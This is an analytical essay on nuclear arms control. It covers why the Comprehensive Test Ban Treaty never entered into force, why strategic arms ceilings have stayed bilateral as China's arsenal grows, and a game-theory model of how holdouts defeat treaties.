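India carried out its threat in August. It first stopped the negotiating committee from adopting the text. Then, with Iran's support, it blocked the Conference from sending the General Assembly even a report that recorded the disagreement but omitted the treaty. The Conference had never before failed to adopt a treaty it had negotiated.

On 22 August, Belgium found a way round the veto. During a speech of thanks moments before the meeting closed, its ambassador asked for the draft treaty to be issued as an official document. Governments often made such requests for agreements negotiated elsewhere, but nobody had ever needed to make one for the Conference's own treaty. The president granted the request before anyone objected. A few hours later in New York, Australia asked the General Assembly to meet and consider the text.

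Australia's resolution had 127 sponsors, more than two-thirds of the Assembly, which ended any prospect of amending the treaty there. Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against it on 10 September, while Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania abstained. Pakistan voted in favour but would not sign, the opposite of what Weston's strategy had predicted. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign, "not now, nor later", and that the treaty would never enter into force while Article XIV remained as it was.

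At a press conference the next day, India's representatives insisted that they still wanted a comprehensive treaty, along with the elimination of nuclear weapons in stages (United Nations, *Press Conference Sponsored by India*, 1996). The General Assembly had rescued the text but could not, without reopening the negotiations, change the list of states that had to ratify it.

### The 1998 tests and the Senate vote

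Vajpayee returned to power in March 1998. India announced three nuclear explosions on 11 May and two more on 13 May, and Pakistan replied with tests on 28 and 30 May. The UN Security Council condemned both countries in June and urged them to join the test ban.

Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Vajpayee who soon became foreign minister, defended India that autumn in his Foreign Affairs essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He argued that decades of Indian restraint had brought no disarmament, while India still had a nuclear-armed China on one border and a hostile Pakistan on another. He saw no reason why nuclear deterrence should be acceptable for the West but not for India.

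Strobe Talbott, the American deputy secretary of state, gave his government's answer in *Dealing with the Bomb in South Asia*, published in the same journal in 1999. The United States wanted India and Pakistan to sign the test ban but would not recognise them as nuclear powers, because recognition would reward them for doing what many other countries had agreed not to do. This is a good answer to India's claim to equal status, but it is less convincing on security, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty did nothing about the Chinese weapons that India feared.

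Singh was more flexible about testing in his essay than Ghose had been. India had declared a moratorium after its explosions, and Singh wrote that it was willing to make this a formal legal commitment. In September 1998 Vajpayee told the General Assembly that India did not want to delay the treaty beyond September 1999. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, offered to join by then if nobody coerced his country. India seems to have found the ban easier to consider once it had completed its tests. France and China had accepted it only after finishing a last series of their own, in January and July 1996.

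Neither country signed. On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty, with 51 votes against and 48 of the 67 needed in favour. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small explosions and that the United States might one day have to test its ageing warheads to make sure they still worked. Johnson found the first argument surprising, because American negotiators had obtained the inspection rules they considered essential. The leaders of Britain, France and Germany had publicly urged the Senate to approve the treaty.

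After the Senate rejected the treaty, the United States could hardly press India or Pakistan to accept an obligation it had refused. President Barack Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification but never brought the treaty to a vote.

### The nine missing ratifications

Russia ratified the treaty in June 2000, and for more than twenty years it could blame the United States for the delay. On 2 November 2023, President Vladimir Putin signed a law revoking the ratification. Russia cited the United States' failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Because the treaty was not in force, Russia did not have to use the withdrawal clause.

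| State | Signed | Last known nuclear explosion | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1996 | September 1992 | The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and has not voted again |
| Russia | 1996 | October 1990, as the Soviet Union | Revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the United States |
| China | 1996 | July 1996 | Supports the treaty officially but has not completed ratification |
| Israel | 1996 | None confirmed | Made ratification depend on timing and the regional situation |
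| Egypt | 1996 | None | Wants Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Iran | 1996 | None | Objected in 1996 to the disarmament terms and to Israel's place in the Middle East group |
| India | No | May 1998 | Observes a moratorium but will not sign |
| Pakistan | No | May 1998 | Would not sign in 1996 until its regional situation allowed it, which others took to mean until India signed |
| North Korea | No | September 2017 | Declared a halt in 2018 and disowned it at the end of 2019 |

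Several of these states are waiting for one another. Pakistan is waiting for India, Egypt wants a concession from Israel, and Russia points to the United States. Many analysts think China is waiting for the United States too. American ratification could therefore lead Russia and China to ratify, but it would not settle the disputes in the Middle East or South Asia and would probably make no difference to North Korea.

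The United States has been moving away from the treaty. On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions. Trump repeated his claim that Russia and China were secretly testing. On 5 November Putin told officials to draw up proposals for possible preparations at Russia's test site.

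In February 2026 an American official told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The CTBTO reported that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart that day, but that they were too weak to establish the cause.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned in August 2026 that a new test could set off "reciprocal tests and an arms race", as Lederer reported. No government has announced a nuclear explosion since Trump's order. But none of the three largest nuclear powers has taken a step towards ratification, and Russia's revocation has raised the number of states whose ratification is still needed from eight to nine.

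### What works without entry into force

The states that signed the treaty set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to get the treaty's institutions ready. As Bauer explains, the Commission is legally a separate international organisation from the one the treaty will create, so it could begin work without the missing ratifications. Its staff have built most of a worldwide network of 337 stations and laboratories that monitor for explosions underground, under water and in the air, and check the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases.

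The monitoring network was about 60 percent complete when North Korea first tested in October 2006, but it still detected the fairly small explosion, at twenty stations by the Commission's count and more than twenty by others. It also detected the five later North Korean tests. Signatories pay for the system and receive its data, whether or not they have ratified the treaty. The Brussels Times reported in August 2026 that funding problems threatened the monitoring.

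Governments have also mostly behaved as if the ban were in force. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. Since the end of May 1998, only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion, and it has done so six times. *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (Kimball, 2025) credits the treaty with establishing a worldwide norm against testing. The treaty is probably not the only reason for this restraint, because Russia, Britain and the United States had stopped testing before it existed, and the big powers can maintain their weapons without explosions.

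A moratorium is easier to end than a treaty obligation. The ratifying states and other signatories meet roughly every two years under Article XIV to call for the missing ratifications. In their 2025 declaration (published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), they stressed that moratoria lack the "permanent and legally binding effect" of a treaty in force, and regretted that the nuclear powers had made no tangible progress since 2023.

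On-site inspections are the main practical loss. If the treaty were in force and China belonged to it, the United States could have requested an inspection of the Chinese test site, which 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have had to approve. Inspectors arriving five years later might not have found much, but an inspection requested promptly after a suspicious event would give governments more evidence than two faint tremors.

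### Would another entry rule have worked?

Ratification dates can be used to test the main alternative rules for entry into force. *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012), a US government list from the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, gives the dates up to 2012. The test assumes that each rule kept the treaty's 180-day wait and that every state ratified when it actually did.

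| Entry rule | When states would have met it | Whom the treaty would bind |
|---|---|---|
| All 44 listed states | Never; the total peaked at 36 and is now 35 | Nobody |
| The five recognised nuclear powers | Never; three had ratified by June 2000, and two remain | Nobody |
| Those five plus India, Pakistan and Israel | Never; three of the eight had ratified by June 2000, and two remain | Nobody |
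| Any 65 states | 20 September 2000, with entry into force on 19 March 2001 | 75 states at first, including France, Britain and Russia |

Gabon was the 65th state to ratify. Ten more ratified during the 180-day wait, bringing the total to the 75 shown in the table. If later ratifications had gone ahead as they did and Russia had remained a party, the treaty would now bind 180 states.

Ramaker's abandoned compromise of 20 June would also have brought the treaty into force. Uganda became the 75th state to ratify in March 2001, well within the five years, so the treaty would have taken effect in March 2002 unless a ratifying state had asked for a conference. Japan's proposal of 30 states would have brought it into force in September 1999, four weeks before the Senate voted. That might have put some pressure on the senators, but the treaty's supporters were 19 votes short.

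States might have acted differently under another rule. Russia ratified in 2000 knowing that the treaty could not bind it until the United States and China ratified. Under a rule of 65, Russia might have waited, because the ban could have bound it while leaving both of them free to test. Its absence would have delayed entry into force by only two weeks, to 3 April 2001. Even if France and Britain had also held back, Kenya would have become the 65th state to ratify in November 2000, and the treaty would have entered into force in May 2001 with no nuclear-armed members.

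### Was Annex 2 a mistake?

Carlson (2019) calls the entry-into-force formula "exceptionally difficult", and Johnson blames it for leaving the treaty in legal limbo. The ratification record supports them, but it also shows that removing India from the list of required ratifiers would not have been enough. The American position of 1996, which required only the five recognised nuclear powers to ratify, would also have failed, because neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty. To get the treaty into force, the negotiators needed a rule that did not require any particular state to ratify.

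Such a rule would have had limited benefits. It could not have stopped the Indian and Pakistani tests, because they took place before even the Japanese proposal would have brought the treaty into force. North Korea would have remained outside the treaty. But France and Britain would have had a permanent legal obligation not to test, and other members could have requested inspections on French and British territory. Russia, if it had still ratified, could have left in 2023 only by withdrawing formally with six months' notice.

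Britain defended the list of required ratifiers by arguing that the nuclear powers wanted the treaty mainly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so a ban without India and Pakistan was worth little to them. But listing India did not bring it in. It gave Indian politicians a grievance and India a veto, and India tested less than two years later. The nuclear powers then continued to refrain from testing for decades while India and Pakistan stayed out, so the ban was evidently worth something to them without those two countries.

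The list gave the nuclear powers a way to support a ban without being bound by it. This has mattered little to France and Britain, which ratified early and have shown no sign of wanting to test again. It matters more to the United States and Russia. Both signed in 1996, both have threatened to resume testing, and either could end its moratorium without withdrawing from a treaty in force.

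## Why have strategic arms ceilings had only two sides?

The United States and Russia are the only nuclear powers that have accepted a treaty limit on their long-range forces. Britain, France and China already had missiles when the first ceiling took effect in 1972, and American and Soviet negotiators argued for years about whether to count them. The negotiators left those missiles out each time, which was feasible while the American and Soviet arsenals were so much larger. Lower ceilings and a growing Chinese arsenal have made it harder to leave other countries' forces out.

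| Agreement | Main limits | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | No new land-based intercontinental missile launchers; 710 American and 950 Soviet launchers on submarines | Expired in 1977 |
| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers a side, falling to 2,250 | Never entered into force |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew |
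| START I (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers a side, carrying 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules | Expired in 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads a side | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads a side, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Expired in February 2026 |

### Allied submarines in SALT I

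The SALT I negotiators defined an intercontinental missile by the distance between their own two countries. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) covered land-based missiles that could fly further than the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the Soviet Union. The *SALT II Treaty* later put that distance at 5,500 kilometres. France could hit Moscow with a missile of half that range, which would not have counted as intercontinental.

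The question of allies came up more directly over submarines. On 17 May 1972, nine days before the signing, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said the Soviet Union would accept up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies together. The American share was 41 submarines and 656 launchers, which left 9 submarines and 144 launchers for Britain and France. If the allies expanded their fleets beyond the submarines already in service or under construction, the Soviet Union would claim the right to add an equal number.

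The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, rejected this reasoning a week later. Both men repeated their positions on the day of the signing, and the agreement limited only American and Soviet submarines.

Semenov had a point, because Soviet planners had to expect British and French submarines to be on the American side in a war. But Smith had good reason to refuse. France had left NATO's military command in 1966, and the United States could not stop it from building submarines. Under Semenov's rule, new French submarines could have raised the Soviet ceiling.

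The two governments could sign the same unequal numbers for different reasons. Semenov said the Soviet lead in submarines partly compensated for the American advantage in deploying theirs from bases abroad. The United States could point to its own leads in bombers and in missiles with several independently aimed warheads, both of which the State Department's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* mentions. Two states can make such a bargain without agreeing on which advantages offset each other. If a third state joined the talks, every such trade would also have to satisfy a state that gained nothing from it.

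Congress approved the agreement but asked that future treaties not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. In November 1974, at Vladivostok, Leonid Brezhnev accepted equal totals of 2,400 launchers and bombers and set aside his demand for compensation for allied forces. SALT II followed the same principle of equal totals.

### British and French missiles in the INF talks

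The demand returned in the 1980s, when the two governments negotiated over missiles that could cross Europe but not the Atlantic. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 kilometres, since 1977. In 1979 NATO decided to prepare new American missiles for Europe while offering talks. Its guidelines excluded allied weapons from the talks and ruled out negotiating any compensation for them, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), an American government history.

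The Soviet Union first proposed limiting itself and NATO to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft each, with British and French forces counted in NATO's total. It then proposed limiting its missiles to 162, the number it counted in the British and French forces. In October 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep about 140 SS-20 launchers in Europe. Their 420 warheads would have matched the Soviet count of British and French warheads.

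Each version would have kept the new American missiles out of Europe. The agency called the claim for compensation contrived. The claim was convenient for Moscow, but Britain and France did have missiles that could destroy Soviet cities. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived in Europe.

The talks resumed in 1985, and Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the demand at his summit with Ronald Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986. Soviet spokesmen soon warned that the demand would return if the United States wanted a missile treaty separate from the other issues discussed there, including missile defence, according to *Reykjavik and European Security*. But in February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to a separate treaty, which did not limit British or French forces. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under it.

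In *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, four former American officials (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) explain why the Soviet Union could give up a whole class of missiles without asking Britain, France or China for anything. Moscow still had thousands of intercontinental weapons, and if these could deter the United States, they could also deter the other three countries.

Between 2005 and 2007 Russia suggested extending the ban to every country, and the United States at first supported the idea. Bohlen and colleagues found in 2012 that no third country had expressed any readiness to join. Disagreement over quotas cannot explain this, because a ban sets the same limit for every country. Bohlen and colleagues' explanation is that missiles of this range are strategic weapons for most of the other countries that have them. China, for example, can reach India, Japan and much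 of Russia with them. The United States and Russia could give them up because they also had longer-range missiles.

### Five members and two sides

START I acquired extra members unintentionally, because the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty in July 1991, broke up that December. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited more than 3,000 strategic nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*.

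The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a *Protocol to the Treaty* in Lisbon on 23 May 1992. The four former Soviet republics together took on the Soviet obligations under START, and "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" in the treaty now meant all four. They shared the single Soviet ceiling, and Article II left them to arrange among themselves how to stay within it and divide the costs. Article V committed Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

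In letters to President George H. W. Bush, the leaders of the three republics promised to eliminate the strategic weapons on their territory within seven years. Belarus made its promise conditional on Russia being ready to receive the weapons. Ukraine asked for international control so that nobody could reuse the warhead components in new weapons.

The protocol required all five states to exchange ratifications before START could take effect. The US Senate gave its consent in October 1992 and the Belarusian parliament in February 1993, but the treaty did not enter into force until 5 December 1994, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (1995). Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that day, after its long negotiation over security assurances and reactor fuel.

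After the last warheads left Belarus in November 1996, START had five members, but only two had nuclear weapons. The ceiling could accommodate the new members because they shared an existing allowance and agreed to give up all their nuclear weapons. Neither arrangement would appeal to China, which does not belong to either side and intends to keep its weapons.

### Why parity is harder among three states

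Two sides can establish parity with a single comparison. If each has 1,550 warheads, neither is behind, and both governments can defend the treaty at home as equal. If a third state also had 1,550, each of the three would match either of the others alone but face 3,100 warheads between them. A government that feared the other two might act together would want to match their combined stock, but the three can't all do that at once.

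A little algebra shows how much they can all have. Suppose each of n states insists on holding at least a fraction *a* of everyone else's combined stock. If the total is T and one state holds x, that state requires

x ≥ a(T − x), or x ≥ aT/(1 + a).

The n states together therefore need at least naT/(1 + a). They can't hold more than T, so na ≤ 1 + a, which gives

a ≤ 1/(n − 1).

If all n states have equal holdings, they reach this limit exactly, because each has one warhead for every n − 1 that the others have combined. The same arithmetic would apply to warships or AI chips.

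| Number of states | Largest fraction that all can have | Combined demand if each wants to match all the others together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% of the total |
| 3 | 1/2 | 150% of the total |
| 5 | 1/4 | 250% of the total |

Demands of different kinds can also clash. Suppose the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia wanted as many as the United States. Both could be satisfied only if China had none.

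This is an illustration, since governments do not usually state their needs as a fraction. The Biden administration explicitly rejected the most demanding version in June 2023, when its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued that the United States could deter its competitors without outnumbering their combined nuclear forces.

The formula also ignores alliances, because it treats every state as equally threatened by all the others. Britain does not need warheads to match American ones, but Russia may add the British and French forces to the American total.

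A state with survivable forces also has less reason to match its rivals' warheads. Britain, for example, keeps at least one missile submarine at sea at all times. As long as Russia can't find it or shoot down its missiles, the number of Russian warheads makes little difference to whether Britain can retaliate. A state that judges its needs this way wants a certain number of surviving warheads, whatever its rivals have, so any number of such states could accept a ceiling together.

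If one state is content with a small deterrent, the problem becomes much easier for the others. China's stockpile is now about 8 percent of the American and Russian stockpiles combined. If China were content with that ratio, the United States and Russia could each have up to 87 percent of the other two countries' combined total. If China wanted half of the American and Russian total, the United States and Russia could each have at most 50 percent. China's intentions therefore matter to a three-way ceiling at least as much as the current size of its stockpile.

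### How an outsider's arsenal gains weight

Estimates of nuclear arsenals use several counts. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. A military stockpile adds the usable warheads in storage, and a total inventory adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The estimates below are for January 2026 and come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook.

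| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The American figure for deployed warheads includes about 100 shorter-range bombs in Europe, which New START did not limit. Even the strategic figures are higher than the treaty's counts, because they include all the weapons at bomber bases, while the treaty counted one per bomber (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*).

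In its last declaration under the treaty, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that there are about 1,596 on Russia's missiles alone, slightly above the old limit. That estimate is too uncertain to prove a breach because it was made without current declarations or inspections.

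Almost all of China's 620 warheads are in storage, so that total is not directly comparable with New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. China has about 17 percent as many stockpiled warheads as the United States and 2 percent as many deployed strategic warheads.

No treaty has limited whole stockpiles, but a hypothetical ceiling on them shows how states outside the agreement matter more as the ceiling falls. The table holds the stockpiles of the other seven nuclear-armed states at current levels.

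| Ceiling on the American and Russian stockpiles, each | China's 620 as a share of one ceiling | The seven outsiders' 1,645 as a share of one ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 17% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 31% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 165% |
| 620 | 100% | 265% |

Something similar has already happened to deployed forces. Britain and France together have about 400 deployed warheads, equal to about 7 percent of START I's limit of 6,000 but 26 percent of New START's 1,550. The comparison is rough because the counting rules differ, but it helps explain why Gorbachev could overlook these forces more easily than a Russian president can now. Bohlen and colleagues wrote that further American and Russian cuts would at some point have to involve third countries.

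China's arsenal is also growing. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, argue that two-sided treaties are no longer adequate and cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035. That would be about 40 percent of the present American stockpile. Even if China passed 1,000 warheads by 2030, SIPRI expects it would have only about a quarter as many as either superpower (Defence Industry Europe, *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*).

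### The end of New START

Trump's first administration tried to bring China into its nuclear arms talks with Russia in 2020. When Chinese diplomats stayed away from talks in Vienna that June, the American envoy put Chinese flags in front of empty seats. New START allowed one five-year extension, which Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used in February 2021.

Putin suspended Russia's participation two years later, during the war in Ukraine, though Russia pledged to stay within the limits. In the speech announcing the suspension, he argued that any return to the treaty would have to take account of British and French weapons as well as American ones. Semenov had made much the same argument in 1972.

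In September 2025, however, Putin offered to keep the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same, and he did not ask for Britain and France to join first. Trump turned the offer down. Shortly before the treaty expired, he promised, "We'll just do a better agreement", and he wanted China included, as Averre (2026) reports in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*. After the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, Russian officials announced they would still keep those limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*.

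Trump called for talks among the United States, Russia and China in September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit*, 2026). On the morning of the Shenzhen summit in November, he told Fox News that China was "going hot and heavy on building nuclear weapons".

The summit produced nothing on arsenals apart from the promised dialogue on nuclear risks. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of the declaration, which contains no proposed limits. Putin said it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

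Including China, as the United States wants, is a reasonable long-term aim but a weaker reason for refusing Putin's offer of a one-year extension. His offer would have kept a limit on the only arsenal comparable to the American one, and the United States would still have had far more warheads than China when the extension ended.

### Why China, Britain and France decline

China's main argument against joining arms talks is that its arsenal is too small. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, told reporters that China would gladly join if the United States came down to its level, but added that he knew this would not happen. In August 2025 a ministry spokesman said it was neither reasonable nor realistic to ask China to negotiate alongside the United States and Russia, because their forces were on such different levels. China also says that it keeps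 only the minimum force it needs for its security and would never use nuclear weapons first.

The numbers support the first claim. The second is harder to judge from outside, because a government can revise what it regards as the minimum. Kristensen and Korda describe a major expansion, including three new fields of missile silos and an early-warning system that could let China launch before incoming missiles landed. China may believe it needs these to survive an American first strike, but they make it harder to assume it will always be content with a small fraction.

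China has shown signs that it might bargain. In his Shenzhen statement, Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked him whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. If he is right, Beijing has kept a version of the condition in private. That cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 stockpiled warheads, still nearly three times China's current number.

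Britain and France set out their conditions in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union wanted to count their missiles. In September 1983 the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told the UN General Assembly that Britain would review its position if the superpowers cut their strategic arsenals very substantially and Soviet defences did not improve significantly. President François Mitterrand told the same session that France would want a much smaller gap between its forces and those of the superpowers, an end to the imbalance in conventional forces, and no race in defences against missiles and submarines.

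The superpowers have since made large cuts. The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986, nearly six times as many as now, and most of the reduction came in the 1990s. But Britain and France have not joined any negotiation on ceilings. Britain raised the upper limit on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads in 2021, and France plans to enlarge its stockpile.

Britain and France can fairly reply that some of their conditions remain unmet. Russia's stockpile is still more than eight times the size of theirs combined, and the treaty that restricted missile defences ended in 2002. They now doubt American protection more than they did in 1983. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, the two governments agreed that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, which remain independent. That agreement strengthens Moscow's case for counting the two forces together.

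China has a larger stockpile than Britain and France, but they have about twelve times as many deployed warheads, so which side matters more to a ceiling depends on whether it limits stockpiles or deployed warheads. If the United States insists on including China, Russia can insist on including Britain and France, which would expand the negotiation from three countries to five.

The United States and China would also disagree about what to limit. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. China would therefore prefer a ceiling on warheads, while the United States would want to limit launchers too.

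Setting the size of China's limit would be just as difficult. If China had the same limit of 1,550 deployed warheads as the United States and Russia, it could deploy about 45 times as many as it does now, which would defeat the American purpose. A lower limit would require China to agree in writing to a permanent second rank. A government that is still building up its arsenal has little reason to accept that.

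The Arms Control Association proposes a way to postpone this argument. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would freeze the size of their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and promise not to add warheads to their existing missiles and bombers. SALT I also began with a freeze, partly because its negotiators could not agree on what equality meant. But both superpowers already had more than a thousand long-range missiles by then. A freeze now would stop China at about a sixth of the American stockpile and block the increases Britain and France plan.

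## When does a holdout defeat an agreement, and which treaty rules help?

A holdout can defeat an agreement by withholding a ratification that the treaty requires, as nine states do with the comprehensive test ban. Even if its ratification isn't required, a holdout can defeat an agreement if the other states conclude that restraint is no longer worthwhile without it. The United States objects to a nuclear ceiling without China for this reason. Economists who study environmental treaties have worked out when states will restrain themselves despite holdouts, and which treaty rules can bring more states in.

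### A model of voluntary membership

No authority can force a sovereign state to join a treaty, so a lasting agreement has to be worth joining and staying in. The economist Scott Barrett modelled this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and found that such agreements tend to achieve little. His *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) reduces the problem to a game that needs only simple algebra.

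In the simplest version there are N identical states. A state that restrains itself loses c and gives a benefit b to every state, including itself and those outside the treaty. Because b is smaller than c, no state restrains itself alone. But c is smaller than Nb, so all the states would be better off if they all restrained themselves. When z states restrain themselves, each gets bz − c and every other state gets bz.

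The members of a treaty decide together whether to exercise restraint. If all k members do, each gains kb and gives up c, so they do it only if kb is at least c. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) calls these conditions internal and external stability. In this game, the stable group size is the smallest k for which kb is at least c.

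In an example with 20 states, b = 3 and c = 10, three members would each get only 9, less than the 10 each would give up, so they would not cooperate. Four members would each get 12, so the stable group has four members.

| Members | Net gain of each member | Net gain of each outsider | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| 12 | 26 | 36 | 33 |
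| 20 | 50 | – | 57 |

A member that left the group of four would lose its gain of 2, because the other three would stop restraining themselves. If the group had five members, any one of them could raise its gain from 5 to 12 by leaving, because the other four would keep restraining themselves. No outsider wants to become the fifth member for the same reason, since its gain would fall from 12 to 5. The four members and 16 outsiders gain 200 in total, a fifth of the 1,000 that all 20 states could have had.

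If each state gave up 58 instead of 10 by exercising restraint, members would benefit only if all 20 states joined. They would all join, but each would gain only 2. This illustrates Barrett's most pessimistic result, that a very large group can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it.

Barrett gets the same small groups even in a version of the model where states always keep their treaty promises, because nothing obliges a state to make the promise. When the burden of restraint is fixed, a treaty that can deter members from leaving can also deter them from cheating, since the worst a cheating member can do is behave like an outsider.

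### What happens if every state must join

Now suppose the treaty takes effect only if all 20 states ratify it. A state that refuses gets nothing, because no state restrains itself, while a state that joins gets 50, so all 20 should join. The rule also protects states that ratify early, because they are not bound until the others are. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), a study of ratification, describes minimum participation rules as a response to this uncertainty about whether others will cooperate.

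A lower threshold also helps. If the treaty needs 12 members, each of the 12 gets 26 and would get nothing by refusing, so a group of 12 can hold together. The eight outsiders get even more, 36 each, compared with 12 if only four states restrained themselves. This gain to outsiders helps explain why, as in Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), states agree to a minimum participation rule even when they do not intend to sign the treaty.

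Requiring every state to join works badly when the states differ. Suppose one of the 20 would lose 70 by restraining itself. Even with full membership it would get benefits of only 60, so it refuses and the treaty fails, although the other 19 could have gained 47 each without it. Its restraint was not worth having, since it would lose 70 to produce benefits of 60 for all the states together. But the rule lets it block the treaty or demand compensation for joining, and the others stand to lose 950 if it refuses.

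Even states that would gain from joining may doubt that all the others will. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) works out how confident they need to be. Suppose a state can secure a payoff s by using its veto, or get a larger payoff B if every state lets the agreement pass. If it thinks each of the other N − 1 states will do so with probability q, independently of the rest, it should let the agreement pass only if

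B × q^(N−1) ≥ s.

If passage is worth twice as much as the veto, a state in a group of three needs to be about 71 percent sure that each of the others will ratify. In a group of 44, the number the comprehensive test ban requires, it needs to be more than 98 percent sure. The formula exaggerates the difficulty for real treaties, because governments ratify in public and can see what others do before deciding. It still shows why a long list of required states is much riskier than the three that the 1963 test ban needed.

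Members may also be unwilling to carry out the threat behind the rule. If one of 20 identical states refuses to join, the other 19 each get nothing if they carry out the threat and 47 if they negotiate a new treaty without it. A state that expects them to renegotiate will stay out and get 57. Others can reason in the same way, and the treaty shrinks until only four members are left. Barrett therefore counts a threat as credible only if the states that must carry it out would not all prefer to renegotiate.

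Under the comprehensive test ban's entry rule, governments threaten to go without the treaty unless every required state ratifies it. They have carried out that threat for thirty years, though hardly by design. Koplow (2017), in *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, points out that the treaty's members can't use its amendment procedure to change the entry rule, because the procedure works only after entry into force. Making a rule hard to change makes the threat more believable, but it also prolongs the failure if a required state refuses anyway.

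### Unequal states, rivals and leakage

The model's biggest weakness is that it treats all states as identical. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) reports that later work by Barrett and others found that differences in states' costs and benefits can allow larger groups and greater gains. But these differences do not always help much. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* cites a 2013 study by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large groups formed only if they included countries that contributed little.

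In the model, outsiders also benefit from the agreement without restraining themselves, but they do not make restraint more burdensome for the members. This assumption is reasonable for many kinds of pollution but wrong for weapons, because a state that limits its forces may become less safe if a rival does not.

Rivalry is easy to add. Let r be the loss that a member suffers because a particular rival stays out. A group of m members will then restrain itself only if

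mb ≥ c + r.

With the numbers above, four members can tolerate a loss of 2 each and ten members a loss of 20. A larger loss defeats the agreement, even if the holdout has no legal power to block it. The size of r depends on what the treaty limits. It was small for the superpowers in 1963, when they could keep testing underground, but under an arsenal ceiling it grows as the ceiling falls. It also varies among members, so a holdout that hardly worries most of them may still cause one to leave.

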